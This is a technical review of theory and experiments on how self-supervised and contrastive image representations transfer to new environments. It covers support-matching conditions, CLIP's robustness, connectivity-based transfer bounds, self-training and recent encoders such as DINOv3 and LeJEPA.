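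Two assumptions relate the environments. The best prediction for an input is the same wherever that input occurs, and every label occurs in every environment. For accuracy, the first assumption is weaker than covariate shift, since only the most likely label has to stay the same. Ruan and colleagues prove that an encoder minimises the risk if and only if it meets two conditions:

- One probe can do as well on its output, across all environments together, as the best predictor can do on the raw inputs.
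- Its output has the same support, meaning the same set of possible values, in every environment.

A probe trained on photographs with such an encoder does as well on sketches as the best predictor trained on sketches. Invariant risk minimization also aims for one probe that is best in every environment, but it does not require every value of the representation to occur in every environment.

Four equally common pictures illustrate the theorem. The table gives the outputs of four encoders. For each encoder, it also gives the highest error on sketches among the probes that do best on photographs.

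| What the encoder outputs | Dog photo | Cat photo | Dog sketch | Cat sketch | Worst error on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the animal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| the animal and the medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| a scrambled code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The encoder that outputs the animal meets both conditions. Inputs with the same output have the same correct label, since otherwise every probe would get one of them wrong. A probe that is best on photographs must therefore label the outputs 0 and 1 correctly. Sketches produce only these outputs, so the probe labels sketches correctly too. The same argument works for any encoder that meets both conditions.

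The other three encoders show why both conditions are necessary. If the encoder also outputs the medium, the values 2 and 3 never occur for photographs, so a probe can assign them any labels without losing accuracy on photographs, and in the worst case it gets both wrong. The constant encoder has the same support in every environment, but its output contains no information about the label. The scrambled code allows a perfect probe for photographs and a perfect probe for sketches, but the two assign opposite labels, which is why the theorem requires a single probe for all environments.

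Many earlier methods tried to give the representations the same distribution in every environment, which is a stronger requirement than having the same support. Suppose dogs make up 90% of the photographs and half of the sketches. If an encoder outputs the animal, its representations have the same support in both environments but different distributions. To make the distributions match, the encoder would have to misidentify some animals.

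The theorem does not cover every failure in a new environment, because support does not depend on frequency. In the lopsided world of the four figures, colour predicts shape 90% of the time, but all four figures occur. An encoder that outputs both shape and colour therefore has the same support as in the balanced world, and is optimal under the theorem. With unlimited labels, the best probe uses shape. But someone with ten labelled figures has a 35% chance of seeing no exception to the colour rule, and could easily fit a probe that uses colour.

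### No free lunch without the target

Checking either condition requires some knowledge of the new environment. Ruan and colleagues prove that without it, no method for choosing an encoder is uniformly better than using a constant encoder. For every new environment where the chosen encoder beats the constant one, there are many where it does worse.

The proof constructs a bad environment. Suppose 60% of the photographs show dogs, so that a probe on a constant representation always answers "dog". If another encoder does better on sketches, its probe must answer something other than "dog" for at least one sketch. In the bad environment, 99% of the inputs are that sketch, now with the correct label "dog", and the rest are photographs. The probe on the constant representation is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, while the other encoder's probe is wrong on at least 99%. Nothing in the photographs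 rules out this environment, because the sketch isn't among them.

However, the sketch may well be a drawing of a cat, and nobody expects an environment where drawings of cats count as dogs. The theorem makes no distinction between such environments and plausible ones. It shows that some assumption about the target is needed, though a modest one might be enough. This is much like the case of unknown tasks, where an encoder needs an assumption about the tasks.

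Ruan and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why algorithms have done little better than ordinary training on benchmarks for new environments. Ordinary training pools the labelled images from all available environments and minimises the error. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that no algorithm in DomainBed, a collection of such benchmarks, beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute this to the benchmarks, in which a single classifier is right in every environment, so pooling loses nothing. Both explanations could be true.

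### Augmentations that hide the environment

Ruan and colleagues show that unlabelled data can replace the labels that the theorem seems to require from every environment, if the augmentation has two properties. First, inputs with the same distribution of augmented versions must have the same best prediction, which is the usual requirement that augmentations preserve labels. Second, the augmentation must be environment-agnostic, meaning that every equivalence class has members in every environment.

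Ordinary image augmentations lack the second property. A crop of a photograph is still recognisably a photograph, so these augmentations never put a photographed dog and a sketched dog in the same class. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits both. Ruan and colleagues use this to explain the robustness of CLIP, which OpenAI trained with a contrastive loss on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Captions are only approximately environment-agnostic, since some mention that the picture is a sketch.

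Let $A$ be the augmented version, such as the caption. An encoder is optimal if it maximises the mutual information between $A$ and $f(X)$ among encoders with the same support in every environment. In practice the constraint becomes a penalty, the domain bottleneck $B$:

$$\min_f\ -I(A;\, f(X)) + \lambda\, B(f(X),\, D),$$

where $D$ is the environment and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. InfoNCE takes the place of the mutual information. One version of the bottleneck, called CAD, compares an input $x$ with the other inputs in a batch:

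$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ from other environments}} \exp(f(x')^\top f(x))}{\sum_{x'} \exp(f(x')^\top f(x))}.$$

The fraction is the share of an image's similarity that goes to images from other environments. The penalty is 2.30 if a tenth of a photograph's similarity goes to the sketches in the batch, and 0.69 if half of it does. The encoder can lower the penalty by mixing photographs and sketches in its representation. The other version penalises the entropy of the representation, so that the representation keeps only what predicts the augmentation. This version needs no record of which environment an image came from, but it was more sensitive to $\lambda$ in the experiments.

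CAD discourages representations from keeping any information about the environment, including harmless differences in how common each animal is. Too strong a penalty can therefore reduce accuracy. In the tests, performance in the target environment improved only until the penalty weight $\lambda$ reached about 100, when performance in the source environment started to fall.

### Tests of 2022

Ruan and colleagues tested the theory on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. To imitate the theorem's worst-case probe, they added wrongly labelled target pictures to the probe's training data with a weight of 0.00001. This weight was too small to disturb the fit in the source environment, but it pushed the probe towards wrong answers wherever the source data didn't determine its predictions. They scored the probe by its log likelihood,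 the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, where 0 is perfect.

The score in the target was −0.8 when the encoder was trained on all four environments and −4.2 when the target was left out. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 45% and 1.5% for the correct label. Guessing evenly among seven classes would score −1.9. The gap supports the claim that the encoder needs information about the target, but the encoder was trained with labels, so this was not a test of self-supervised learning.

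A more realistic version used held-out pictures and an ordinary linear probe. Accuracy in new environments was 96.7% with the bottleneck, 95.9% without it and 82.6% when encoder training omitted the target. The first two figures have reported uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the bottleneck probably helped slightly.

The choice of positive pairs mattered more. With SimCLR's augmentations and the same bottleneck, accuracy fell to 61.7%. Training on pairs of pictures from the same class and environment, which are not environment-agnostic, still gave 96.2% accuracy on PACS, which the theory would not predict. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four datasets, such pairs gave 77.5%, compared with 84.7% for pairs that crossed environments.

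In a practical test, Ruan and colleagues froze CLIP, put a small network on top, and trained that network with labels and the CAD bottleneck on every environment except the target. They did the same with DINO, which was pretrained with ordinary image augmentations. The ordinary-training baseline fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels. The usual protocol for this test was to choose settings, such as the learning rate, by accuracy in the target environment, which a real user could not measure.

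| Model | PACS, settings chosen on target | PACS, settings chosen on source | TerraIncognita, settings chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 85.5% | 53.0% |
| DINO, tuned with bottleneck | 76.1% | 75.4% | 25.9% |
| CLIP, not tuned | 93.7% | 93.5% | 36.9% |
| CLIP, tuned with bottleneck | 94.9% | 93.5% | 40.6% |

CLIP had nearly all of its lead on PACS before tuning, and the bottleneck's gain of 1.2 points disappeared when the settings were chosen using the source environments. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera pictures, ordinary training did far better. Ruan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained few such pictures.

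The gap between CLIP and DINO is weak evidence for environment-agnostic augmentations, because the two models also differ in the amount and variety of their training images. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP reached 92.0% after tuning, so CLIP's larger network does not explain its lead over ordinary training.

### Captions or training data

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested directly whether captions make a model more robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with their class labels. Training with captions did not increase effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a change of environment minus the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models with the same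 ImageNet score would reach.

They also trained SimCLR on the images from a collection of 15 million captioned pictures, without the captions, then fine-tuned it on class labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average in other environments, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9% on the same collection. SimCLR's crops are not environment-agnostic, so this result is evidence against captions being the cause of CLIP's robustness. But the class labels came from matching class names to words in the captions of 1.7 million pictures, and class names contain even less information about the environment than captions do. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP's robustness does not need a language model, but it does not rule out a role for environment-agnostic pairing.

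Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP does well in the test environments because its training data included them. They sorted a web collection into natural images and renditions, such as paintings and sketches, and trained CLIP on 57 million captioned natural images. Its accuracy on renditions was 17.8%. Replacing 16 million of the natural images with renditions raised this to 42.1%, while accuracy on natural images barely changed.

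This also counters an earlier argument that CLIP had learned general representations. The evidence was a study, cited in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), that removed the training images most similar to the test sets and found CLIP still robust. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

The data explanation and the theory of Ruan and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. The no-free-lunch result implies that an encoder trained without renditions has no guarantee of performing well on them, whatever captions it trained on. If the training data include both photographs and renditions, captions could help by linking the two.

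In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested it on sketches. Its accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on natural images, 30.1% after adding other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when training also included sketches of the tested classes. Training on varied styles therefore gives some protection in an unseen environment, but much less than training on that environment.

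They also tested whether captions that never mention the environment are enough. When half of the captions named the style, CLIP classified Quickdraw's very crude drawings with 50.7% accuracy for classes it had seen drawn that way and 1.7% for other classes. When no captions named the style, the representations of Quickdraw images moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 0.7%. Bringing the representations of different environments closer together does not help if drawings of a dog end up among photographs of something else, as with the scrambled code in the table of encoders.

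It is still unclear whether language itself makes models more robust. Kempf and colleagues found CLIP consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles. But *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found that language-image models with high accuracy were less robust than ordinary classifiers when the quantity and diversity of data were equal.

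### Results from 2024 to 2026

Accuracy on PACS is now so high that the benchmark barely separates methods. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), CLIP reaches 96.1% with no labelled examples, by comparing each image with the names of the classes, and a tuned version reaches 97.5%. TerraIncognita is still hard, and there untuned CLIP reaches 34.4% and the tuned version 57.1%. The paper also lists DINOv2, a successor to DINO that likewise learns without captions, among the encoders on which a linear probe already does well. DINO's weak results in 2022 may therefore not reflect a general limit of ordinary image augmentations.

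Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how similar CLIP's representation of a picture was to its representation of the correct class name before any tuning. After tuning on other environments, accuracy was close to perfect for pictures with high similarity and could be almost zero for those with low similarity. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. The tuning methods mostly preserved what CLIP had learned in pretraining, and the newest did no better than older ones on the difficult pictures. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets less like ImageNet.

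CLIP keeps an advantage in some tasks. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026) tests how well models trace a faked image to the method that made it. DINO models did well overall in easier tests, but fine-tuned CLIP models beat them by 20–25% when both the environment and the forgery method were new. The paper attributes this to the general semantic knowledge CLIP acquired in pretraining. As in 2022, the models' training data also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of captions.

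### When the correct label depends on the environment

The theorem assumes that the best prediction for an input never changes. Zhu and colleagues study cases where it does, such as judging whether a comment is offensive, where readers disagree. Suppose one reader calls a certain comment offensive 90% of the time and another 20%. A classifier given only the comment does best by predicting "offensive", and is wrong 45% of the time on average. A classifier also given the reader's identity can predict each reader's more likely answer, which lowers the average error to 15%.

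Zhu and colleagues prove that the benefit of knowing the environment is at most the probability that the informed and uninformed classifiers disagree. The benefit is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed classifier's margin, the gap in probability between its two most likely labels. In the example, the upper bound is 50 points, and the benefit equals the lower bound of 30. An encoder that sees only the comment cannot recover this loss, so reducing it takes more information about the environment, such as the reader's age or other texts by the same person.

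### Restricted probes

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that matching supports is necessary because probes may be any function, and they expect a weaker condition to suffice for a restricted class. Suppose an encoder outputs −1 for cat photographs, 1 for dog photographs, −2 for cat sketches and 2 for dog sketches. The supports for photographs and sketches have no value in common, so some unrestricted probe is perfect on photographs and wrong about every sketch. But a linear probe on one number is a threshold, and any threshold that separates −1 from 1 also separates −2 from 2. Every linear probe that is perfect on photographs is therefore perfect on sketches.

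Matching supports is not sufficient for restricted probes either. A linear probe on shape and colour must get at least one of the four figures wrong in the Match task. In the lopsided world, the best linear probe misclassifies one of the rare figures, such as the blue circle, and has an error of 5%. A probe that misclassifies blue circles has an error of at least 45% in a world with the same support where 45% of the figures are blue circles.

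Ruan and colleagues used linear probes in all their experiments, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) distinguishes necessary from sufficient conditions differently. It treats retaining all the information about features whose relation to the label is stable as necessary, and argues that existing methods mostly pursue sufficient conditions instead. A representation can retain those features without removing everything else, so photographs and sketches may still be represented differently. Whether a probe transfers then depends on how the classes and environments are arranged in the representation and on how the probe is fitted.

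## Transfer to new environments when the features still differ between them

A probe trained on sketches can work on photographs even if the encoder represents the two very differently. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this for contrastive pretraining in *Connect, Not Collapse*. They pretrained on unlabelled images from two environments, trained a classifier with labels from only one of them (the source), and tested it on the other (the target). The features still differed between the environments, yet target accuracy was about as high as with methods designed to remove such differences.

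### Four pictures and their positive pairs

Shen and colleagues explain the result with four pictures: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Augmentations sometimes blur the difference between pictures, since a tight crop can make a clock look like a butterfly and a colour change can make a photo look like a sketch. Suppose that an augmentation leaves a picture as it is with probability 0.6, changes only its class with probability 0.2, changes only its medium with probability 0.15, and changes both with probability 0.05. If one view shows a clock photo, the other view in the positive pair is then

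- a clock photo 42.5% of the time,
- a butterfly photo 25.5% of the time,
- a clock sketch 20% of the time,
- a butterfly sketch 12% of the time.

The eigenvalues of the two-view operator are 0.36 for the medium, 0.25 for the class and 0.09 for their product. An encoder trained with the spectral contrastive loss and limited to three coordinates keeps the constant, the medium and the class, and drops the product. Each coordinate's size is the square root of its eigenvalue, so the medium coordinate is $\pm 0.6$ and the class coordinate is $\pm 0.5$. The clock sketch is at distance 1.0 from the butterfly sketch and 1.2 from the clock photo, so it is closer to the wrong class in its own environment than to its own class in the other environment.

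The two sketches differ only in the class coordinate, so the linear probe that separates them with the widest margin uses only that coordinate and labels both photos correctly. Shen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an augmentation is most likely to change neither class nor medium and least likely to change both.

If the augmentation changes both class and medium with probability 0.15 and only the medium with probability 0.05, the product's eigenvalue rises to 0.25 and the class's falls to 0.09. The encoder then keeps the product instead of the class. On sketches the product separates clocks from butterflies perfectly, but on photos its sign flips, so the same kind of probe labels every photo wrongly.

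### Why matching supports is not needed here

Sketches and photos have no representation in common in this example, so the support-matching condition of Ruan and colleagues fails. In the earlier example with a single coordinate, allowing only linear probes was enough for transfer without it. Here that is not enough. With the original augmentation, probes that are all perfect on the two sketches differ widely on photos:

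| Probe, among those that are perfect on sketches | Error on photos |
|---|---|
| The worst function of any kind | 100% |
| The worst linear probe | 50% |
| The linear probe with the widest margin | 0% |

The worst linear probe adds the medium coordinate to its score and subtracts 0.6. This leaves the scores of sketches unchanged but lowers every photo's score by 1.2, so the probe classifies both photos as butterflies. A regularised probe avoids this because weight on the medium does not help it fit the sketches. The guarantee therefore depends on the fitting rule. It also requires unlabelled photos during pretraining and augmentations that connect the environments in the right way. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch result, which concerns encoders chosen without any knowledge of the target.

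### Many classes and random links

The general theorem uses a stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks with communities. There are $r$ classes, with $n$ inputs of each class in each environment. Any two inputs form a link, and so a possible positive pair, with a probability that depends only on what they share:

| Class | Environment | Probability of a link |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | $\rho$ |
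| same | different | $\alpha$ |
| different | same | $\beta$ |
| different | different | $\gamma$ |

The conditions are $\rho > \max(\alpha, \beta)$ and $\min(\alpha, \beta) > \gamma$. The encoder has $r+1$ coordinates, and the probe is a linear one fitted to the source labels by least squares with a penalty of strength $\eta$ on its weights. If $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least 0.999 the error in the target is at most of order

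$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(r)}{\eta^4\,(\min(\alpha,\beta) - \gamma)^2\, n}.$$

Shen and colleagues also prove that another linear classifier can identify the environment from the same representation with low error. Both results extend the four-picture example, because the links in a large random network follow the same pattern on average.

The bound describes how the error behaves as $n$ grows, but it is not useful for computing the error's value. The theorem requires $\eta < (\alpha - \gamma)/(8r\rho)$, so with ten classes $\eta$ is below 1/80 and the factor $1/\eta^4$ exceeds 40 million. The model also treats all classes and environments symmetrically, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

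They also construct a case in which contrastive pretraining succeeds, but ordinary training on the source labels and domain-adversarial training (DANN) can both fail. DANN trains an encoder so that a classifier cannot tell the environments apart. In this case, some target inputs are not augmentations of any source input. Ordinary training leaves their labels undetermined, and DANN can match the environments with the classes swapped. Both can have an error of 1/3, while a linear probe on the contrastive representation has zero error.

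### How connected real environments are

Shen and colleagues estimated the connections in real data by training classifiers to distinguish augmented images of two groups, such as clock photos and clock sketches. A higher error suggests more overlap between the groups. They used DomainNet, which has 40 classes in four environments, and Living-17, which has 17 classes of living things, with different kinds of each class in the source and target. They repeated the measurement on representations from encoders trained with SwAV and with DANN.

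| Groups compared | Living-17, images | DomainNet, images | DomainNet, SwAV | DomainNet, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, different environment | 36.6% | 27.4% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| Different class, same environment | 21.4% | 32.9% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Both different | 19.6% | 25.1% | 2.5% | 3.9% |

Groups that differ in both class and environment are the easiest to tell apart in every column, as the theory requires, though the margin is only two points on DomainNet's images. SwAV's representation separates environments about as well as classes, while DANN's separates environments less well.

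The ratios between these errors also predicted which transfers worked. Shen and colleagues fitted the formula $(\alpha/\gamma)^{w_1}(\beta/\gamma)^{w_2}$ to SwAV's accuracy on 12 pairs of DomainNet environments, measured as the gain over the worst source for the same target. The formula explained 78% of the variation, compared with an average of 21% for methods without contrastive pretraining. Two weights fitted to 12 pairs are not much evidence, but a direct intervention on Living-17 gave a consistent result. Pretraining only on the images that a classifier could most confidently assign to an environment, which do least to link the two environments, lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16 points compared with random subsets of the same size.

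Shen and colleagues also compared the directions that linear classifiers use. The direction for a class had a cosine of less than 0.02 with the direction for the environment, which they take as a sign that the two are disentangled. This is weak evidence, because random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The cosine between class directions learned separately in the source and in the target was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. These directions are related, but a probe trained in the source clearly differs from one trained on target labels.

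### Target accuracy in 2022

The accuracy tests used no target labels. They involved fine-tuning the whole network, while the theory is about a linear probe. SENTRY is a self-training method, which trains the model on labels that the model assigns to target images. The table gives the better of its results with two sets of augmentations, and the other rows use strong augmentations.

| Training | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
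|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| DANN | 45.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| SENTRY | 31.6% | 75.5% | 58.9% | 53.8% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 75.4% |
| The same, with more unlabelled environments | 51.7% | 82.0% | 65.9% | not tested |

Contrastive pretraining was within a point of the best other method on DomainNet and Living-17 and ahead on the other two benchmarks. Adding unlabelled images from related environments helped in every test, though the other methods did not get that extra data. Shen and colleagues mention that contrastive pretraining does not do well on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, and suggest that poor connections between environments might explain this.

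### A weaker condition and a different probe

The block model requires two inputs that share only an environment to be more connected than two inputs that share neither class nor environment. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, drop this requirement and the model's symmetry. They assume only that a target input, such as a dog photo, is more strongly connected to its own class in the source (dog sketches) than to other classes there (cat sketches). The same graph can then explain transfer from sketches to photos when the task is to tell dogs from cats, and transfer from dogs to cats when the task is to tell photos from sketches.

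Their probe is simple. If $b_i$ is the average representation of class $i$ in the source and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of second moments of the representation on unlabelled data, the probe predicts

$$\arg\max_i\ \langle f(x),\, \Sigma^{t-1} b_i \rangle.$$

For $t = 1$, the probe compares an input with the class averages. If the encoder has enough coordinates to reproduce the graph exactly, the score for a class is proportional to the strength of the input's connections to that class in the source. In the four-picture example, a clock photo pairs with a clock sketch 20% of the time and with a butterfly sketch 12% of the time, so the probe predicts "clock".

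Larger values of $t$ favour directions in which the representation varies more. An encoder with four coordinates would also keep the product, which points toward the wrong class on photos. At $t=1$ the class has weight 0.25 and the product 0.09, a ratio of 2.8. At $t=2$ the ratio is 7.7, because the eigenvalues are squared. In graph terms, $t$ is the number of steps in a random walk, and the probe predicts the source class that the walk is more likely to reach. If the walk is too long, its endpoint barely depends on where it started.

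This also shows that the scale of the coordinates matters for transfer. Whitening the four coordinates to the same size would make the class and the product cancel exactly on photos. The probe would still classify every sketch correctly but could not tell a clock from a butterfly in any photo.

The theorem requires that every target input's connection to the correct source class be about eight times as strong as its connection to any wrong one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the probe in the four-picture example is perfect even though the connections are 20% and 12%. A second theorem requires only that the connections be strong enough on average, but its error bound grows with the inverse eighth power of a number that measures how hard it is to split a cluster in two. When that number is 0.5, the factor is 256.

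HaoChen and colleagues tested the probe on frozen encoders, using the output of the projection head. The target accuracy was as follows.

| Probe fitted to source labels | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages, $t=1$ | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages, $t=2$ | 72.0% | 65.1% |

The class averages did worse than the ordinary probe in the source but much better in the target. The encoder was the same in all three rows, so the gain of 17 to 19 points came only from the choice of linear probe. Choosing the probe by source accuracy would have meant using the one that did worse in the target.

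### Adding self-training

An ordinary source probe may not transfer this well, even after contrastive pretraining. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) trained two linear probes on each frozen encoder, one with source labels and one with target labels. Contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of the target-trained probe by about 14 points, so the features allowed better linear classification of the target data. But the source-trained probe was still much less accurate than the target-trained one.

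Garg and colleagues narrowed that gap with self-training. They first pretrained with SwAV on unlabelled source and target images, then used the resulting classifier to label target images and trained on those labels. Average target accuracy over eight benchmarks was 48.9% with source labels only, 57.0% with self-training alone, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining alone and 67.6% with both. When labelled and unlabelled images came from the same environment, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

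They explain the difference with a small model. Each input has five coordinates that carry a weak but reliable signal and 20 that equal the label in the source but are noise in the target. A linear classifier trained on the source relies mostly on the 20 coordinates and is right about 52% of the time in the target. Self-training makes such a classifier worse because most of the labels it assigns depend on noise. Contrastive training with an augmentation that randomly shrinks each coordinate keeps both kinds of feature but strengthens the reliable one. The classifier's first guesses on the target are then good enough for self-training to remove most of its reliance on the noise, and accuracy becomes nearly perfect.

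In this model the augmentation uses no information about which features are reliable, and contrastive training alone does not transfer perfectly. Garg and colleagues argue that the connection conditions of the earlier theorems fail here because the augmentation never fully hides the misleading feature. The unlabelled target data also matter. When Garg and colleagues pretrained SwAV on source images alone and then applied self-training, average accuracy was about the same as when they pretrained it on both environments without self-training.

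### Aligning the worst pair of views

All of these methods need unlabelled target data. Without it, the augmentations have to simulate the new environment. Zhao and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss controls the error of a linear probe on the augmented training data, so good performance extends to environments that resemble the augmented data. For instance, if the training digits are grey and the target digits are red, random colouring during pretraining should help.

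An average over augmentations can still hide failures on rare ones, as their example with a random multiplier showed. Their method, ArCL, replaces the average distance between views with the largest:

$$L_{AR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \sup_{A, A'} \lVert f(A(x)) - f(A'(x)) \rVert^2.$$

If the augmentations can create two environments, a linear probe's error differs between them by at most a constant times the size of the probe's weights times $L_{AR}$. When this bound is small, the probe works about equally well in all such environments. The bound does not cover environments that the augmentations cannot create.

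In practice, ArCL approximates the largest distance by sampling $m$ views of each image. The theoretical bound on the sampling error shrinks only as $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the augmentation. With ten parameters, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many views. The experiments used at most eight views, and the gains were already levelling off.

Zhao and colleagues trained a MoCo encoder on ImageNet for 50 more epochs, with and without ArCL. With four views, linear probes on nine other datasets averaged 74.4% accuracy with ArCL and 72.2% without it. With fine-tuning, the averages were 86.4% and 83.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself was slightly lower with ArCL, at 69.8% against 70.6%. Training on the average distance over the same number of views gave no comparable gain, which suggests that the gain came from using the worst pair. However, they fitted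 a new probe to each dataset, whereas the theorem is about one probe used in several environments, so these results support the method more than the explanation.

### Misleading factors within a batch

*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how training batches contribute to poor transfer. Like ReLIC, it treats each image as its own class, so each batch becomes a small classification task. If one photograph in the batch has a beach in the background and another has a forest, the encoder can match views by background and ignore the objects. The shortcuts that help with matching differ from batch to batch, so no single correction removes them all.

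One remedy is to choose batches in which the misleading factor $s$ is independent of the image's identity. If every photograph in a batch shows a beach, for example, the encoder cannot use the background to tell which view belongs to which image. A theorem shows that if both identity and $s$ can be recovered from a view, apart from noise, then an encoder that is optimal for such batches has the lowest worst-case loss over all the ways $s$ could depend on identity.

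That loss is for matching views, so the theorem does not directly bound the error on a downstream label. The theorem also depends on finding $s$, which is not observed. Qiang and colleagues fit a variational autoencoder, a generative model with hidden variables, and assume that the distribution of $s$ given the image belongs to a standard family. They use this model to compute how likely each identity would be given an image's $s$, then fill a batch with images for which these probabilities are most alike. The batch has the desired independence if the probabilities match exactly, but in practice they match only approximately. They report that the computation needed to select a batch grows with the square of the dataset's size.

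With the new batches, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 1,000 passes rose from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR, from 73.3% to 75.9% for Barlow Twins and from 75.3% to 77.4% for SwAV. On miniImageNet, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1% in tests with five classes and one labelled image per class.

These gains are sizeable for a change that doesn't alter the loss, but the evidence for the causal explanation is weaker. The ImageNet test uses the same kind of photographs as pretraining, and in the other tests a new predictor is trained for each task. In none of the tests is a probe trained in one environment and applied unchanged in another. Batches of similar images also make the negatives harder to tell apart, which could improve the features for reasons unrelated to misleading factors.

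### Bounds for shifted classes

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, extend the latent-class analysis of Arora and colleagues, in which a probe compares an input with the average representation of each class. They let the average of each downstream class differ from that of the matching pretraining class by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. If representations have length at most $R$ and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of score, the shift can change the loss by at most

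$$2LR\varepsilon.$$

With $L = R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.2. For classes absent from pretraining, they instead measure how far the new class average lies from the region spanned by the old ones.

The published bound subtracts this quantity, which would mean that a larger shift gives a better guarantee. Adding it is safer, since the shift can move the loss in either direction. The proof also evaluates the probe on inputs from the pretraining classes, so it covers a probe built from shifted averages but not the harder case in which the test inputs have shifted too.

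They tested shifted inputs by applying a probe built from CIFAR-10 class averages to CIFAR-10 images corrupted in the same ways as those of ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class averages moved farther from their original positions. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the true classes with clusters found without labels. Movement of the averages is thus a reasonable warning sign, but it need not cause the errors, since heavier corruption could both move the averages and blur the classes.

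### Measurements of 2025 and 2026

Recent encoders perform much better on shifted photographs than those of 2022. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for linear probes trained on ImageNet and tested on its variants. DINOv3 scored 10 points higher than DINOv2, the previous best self-supervised encoder, on the renditions of ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on sketches, and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. It was also the most robust to the corruptions of ImageNet-C among the models compared, including those trained with labels or captions. These tests are the most relevant here because the probe stays the same when the environment changes. But DINOv3 is also larger than DINOv2 and was trained on more images, so the gains don't show that its training objective is better.

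For the newer joint-embedding methods, most results concern new tasks, with a new probe for each. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares encoders by ImageNet accuracy and by the average accuracy of linear probes on eight other datasets. A small vision transformer trained with LeJEPA reached 62.5% on ImageNet and 68.7% on the other datasets after 100 passes through ImageNet, and 66.4% and 71.9% after 300. λ-JEPA, which uses a different penalty against collapse, was 8.9 points ahead of LeJEPA on the other datasets after 100 passes. After 400 passes, λ-JEPA reached 79.3% on those datasets, about the same as DINO and iBOT after 300. Those older methods rely on a collection of training tricks instead of an explicit penalty against collapse.

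*Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) tests LeJEPA on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. LeJEPA models pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another with different detector settings did better than the same networks trained from scratch. On the original dataset, LeJEPA also beat the other pretraining methods, most clearly with a frozen encoder. The transfer test excluded those methods because of the computation required, so it shows that LeJEPA's representations transfer, but not whether they transfer better than those from the other methods.

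Another option is to pretrain on the target data itself. Balestriero and LeCun trained small LeJEPA models from scratch on Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images, and compared them with DINOv2, DINOv3 and I-JEPA, which had learned from ordinary photographs. They varied the number of labels per class and used three random seeds. The small models did substantially better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, both with a linear probe and with full fine-tuning. This agrees with what Garg and colleagues found when they left the target images out of pretraining. But galaxies look little like ordinary photographs, so the advantage of pretraining on the target may be much smaller for kinds of image that are common on the web.
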